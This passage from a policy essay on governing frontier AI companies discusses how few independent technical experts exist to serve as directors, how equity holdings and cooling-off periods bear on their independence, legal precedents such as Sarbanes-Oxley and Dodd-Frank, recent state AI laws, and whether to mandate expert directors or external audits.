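Every design needs people who understand frontier models, and few of those people are independent of the developers. Suppose 300 people in the world have the knowledge and seniority for a board seat. If 200 of them work for a developer or own shares in one, and half of the rest decline or already advise a rival, 50 are left. Giving five experts to each of the 12 companies in the 2025 study would take 60 people. Fan and Nguyen's committees would take 36, and one expert per company would take 12. Outside reviewers would recruit from the same group. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the American venture capital association publish a list of candidates, but its members invest in the companies those candidates would oversee.

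Shares are a particular problem because developers pay researchers partly in stock. A former employee with $10 million in stock would lose $500,000 if a delayed release cut the price by 5 per cent. Anthropic says outside evaluators should have no equity in, or financial dependence on, the company they evaluate. An expert director could meet the same standard by selling any shares before joining the board, but might still have old friends at the company or hope for a future job there.

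Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A longer wait makes the expert more independent but leaves their knowledge more out of date. That drawback is large in AI, where Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Paul Christiano's case shows how hard it is to be both independent and technically current. After leaving OpenAI, he kept up with the field partly through his government work testing frontier models. Recusing himself from that testing protects his independence but removes some of the hands-on work that kept him current. Professors such as Zico Kolter can stay current through their own research, though they usually can't study the largest models from the inside. Full-time safety committee staff could help with both problems, since the directors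 would then need judgement more than up-to-date technical detail.

Two or three experts seem a reasonable target for a board of ordinary size, provided they come from different employers and different parts of the field. They would be most useful on a committee whose approval the company needs and which receives unredacted reports from an outside team. A lay majority would still choose the chief executive and question the experts.

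### Should the law require expert directors?

American law already has rules on directors' expertise in two areas. One is finance. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert and, if not, to explain why. The definition is broad enough to include a chief executive who has supervised a finance chief.

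The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further and required large listed bank holding companies to have a risk committee with at least one risk management expert. The threshold was $10 billion in assets until Congress raised it to $50 billion in 2018. Lam and Potter's *In Search of Risk Experts for Boards* (2012) found that only 44 per cent of the 100 largest American banks had a director who might qualify. It also noted that the Act set no detailed criteria for who counts as an expert. Banks held more capital after the Act, though stricter supervision may explain that.

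In March 2022 the SEC proposed a similar rule for cybersecurity, requiring listed companies to disclose which directors had expertise in it, but it dropped that requirement from the final rule in July 2023. It agreed that managers design and run a company's defences, and that directors with broad experience of managing risk can often oversee them without specialist knowledge. That reasoning is weaker for frontier AI, which lacks the established standards and experienced auditors that a lay director can rely on in cybersecurity.

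The state laws on frontier AI deal mainly with disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's will impose similar duties from January 2027. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state. None of these requirements concerns directors' qualifications. But California requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and to share what it receives with directors at least once a quarter. Directors will therefore hear warnings that managers might have filtered out, even if no one on the board can judge them.

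A legal requirement for technical expertise could help where a founder controls the votes and does not want a critic on the board. But a broad definition of expertise would let companies relabel existing directors as experts, as many did with cybersecurity, and a strict one would be hard to meet while so few candidates are independent. A court may also hold directors' expertise against them, as Clovis Oncology's directors found. The SEC's rule protects an audit committee's financial expert from extra liability under securities law, and an AI rule would probably need similar protection to avoid deterring candidates.

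Fan and Nguyen's state-law rule would also have to pass in Delaware to bind OpenAI and Anthropic, because the state where a company is incorporated normally governs its internal affairs. Even then, a company could reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024.

Requiring outside review looks more practical for now. Anthropic (2026) has itself proposed that governments require frontier developers to use external evaluators, which would prevent companies from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient. Brundage and colleagues would add a body to set standards for the auditors and disqualify bad ones, like the one that has overseen companies' financial auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Lawmakers could also require each developer to give its board the auditors' full report and disclose publicly which independent directors have the training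 to assess it, or explain why none do.
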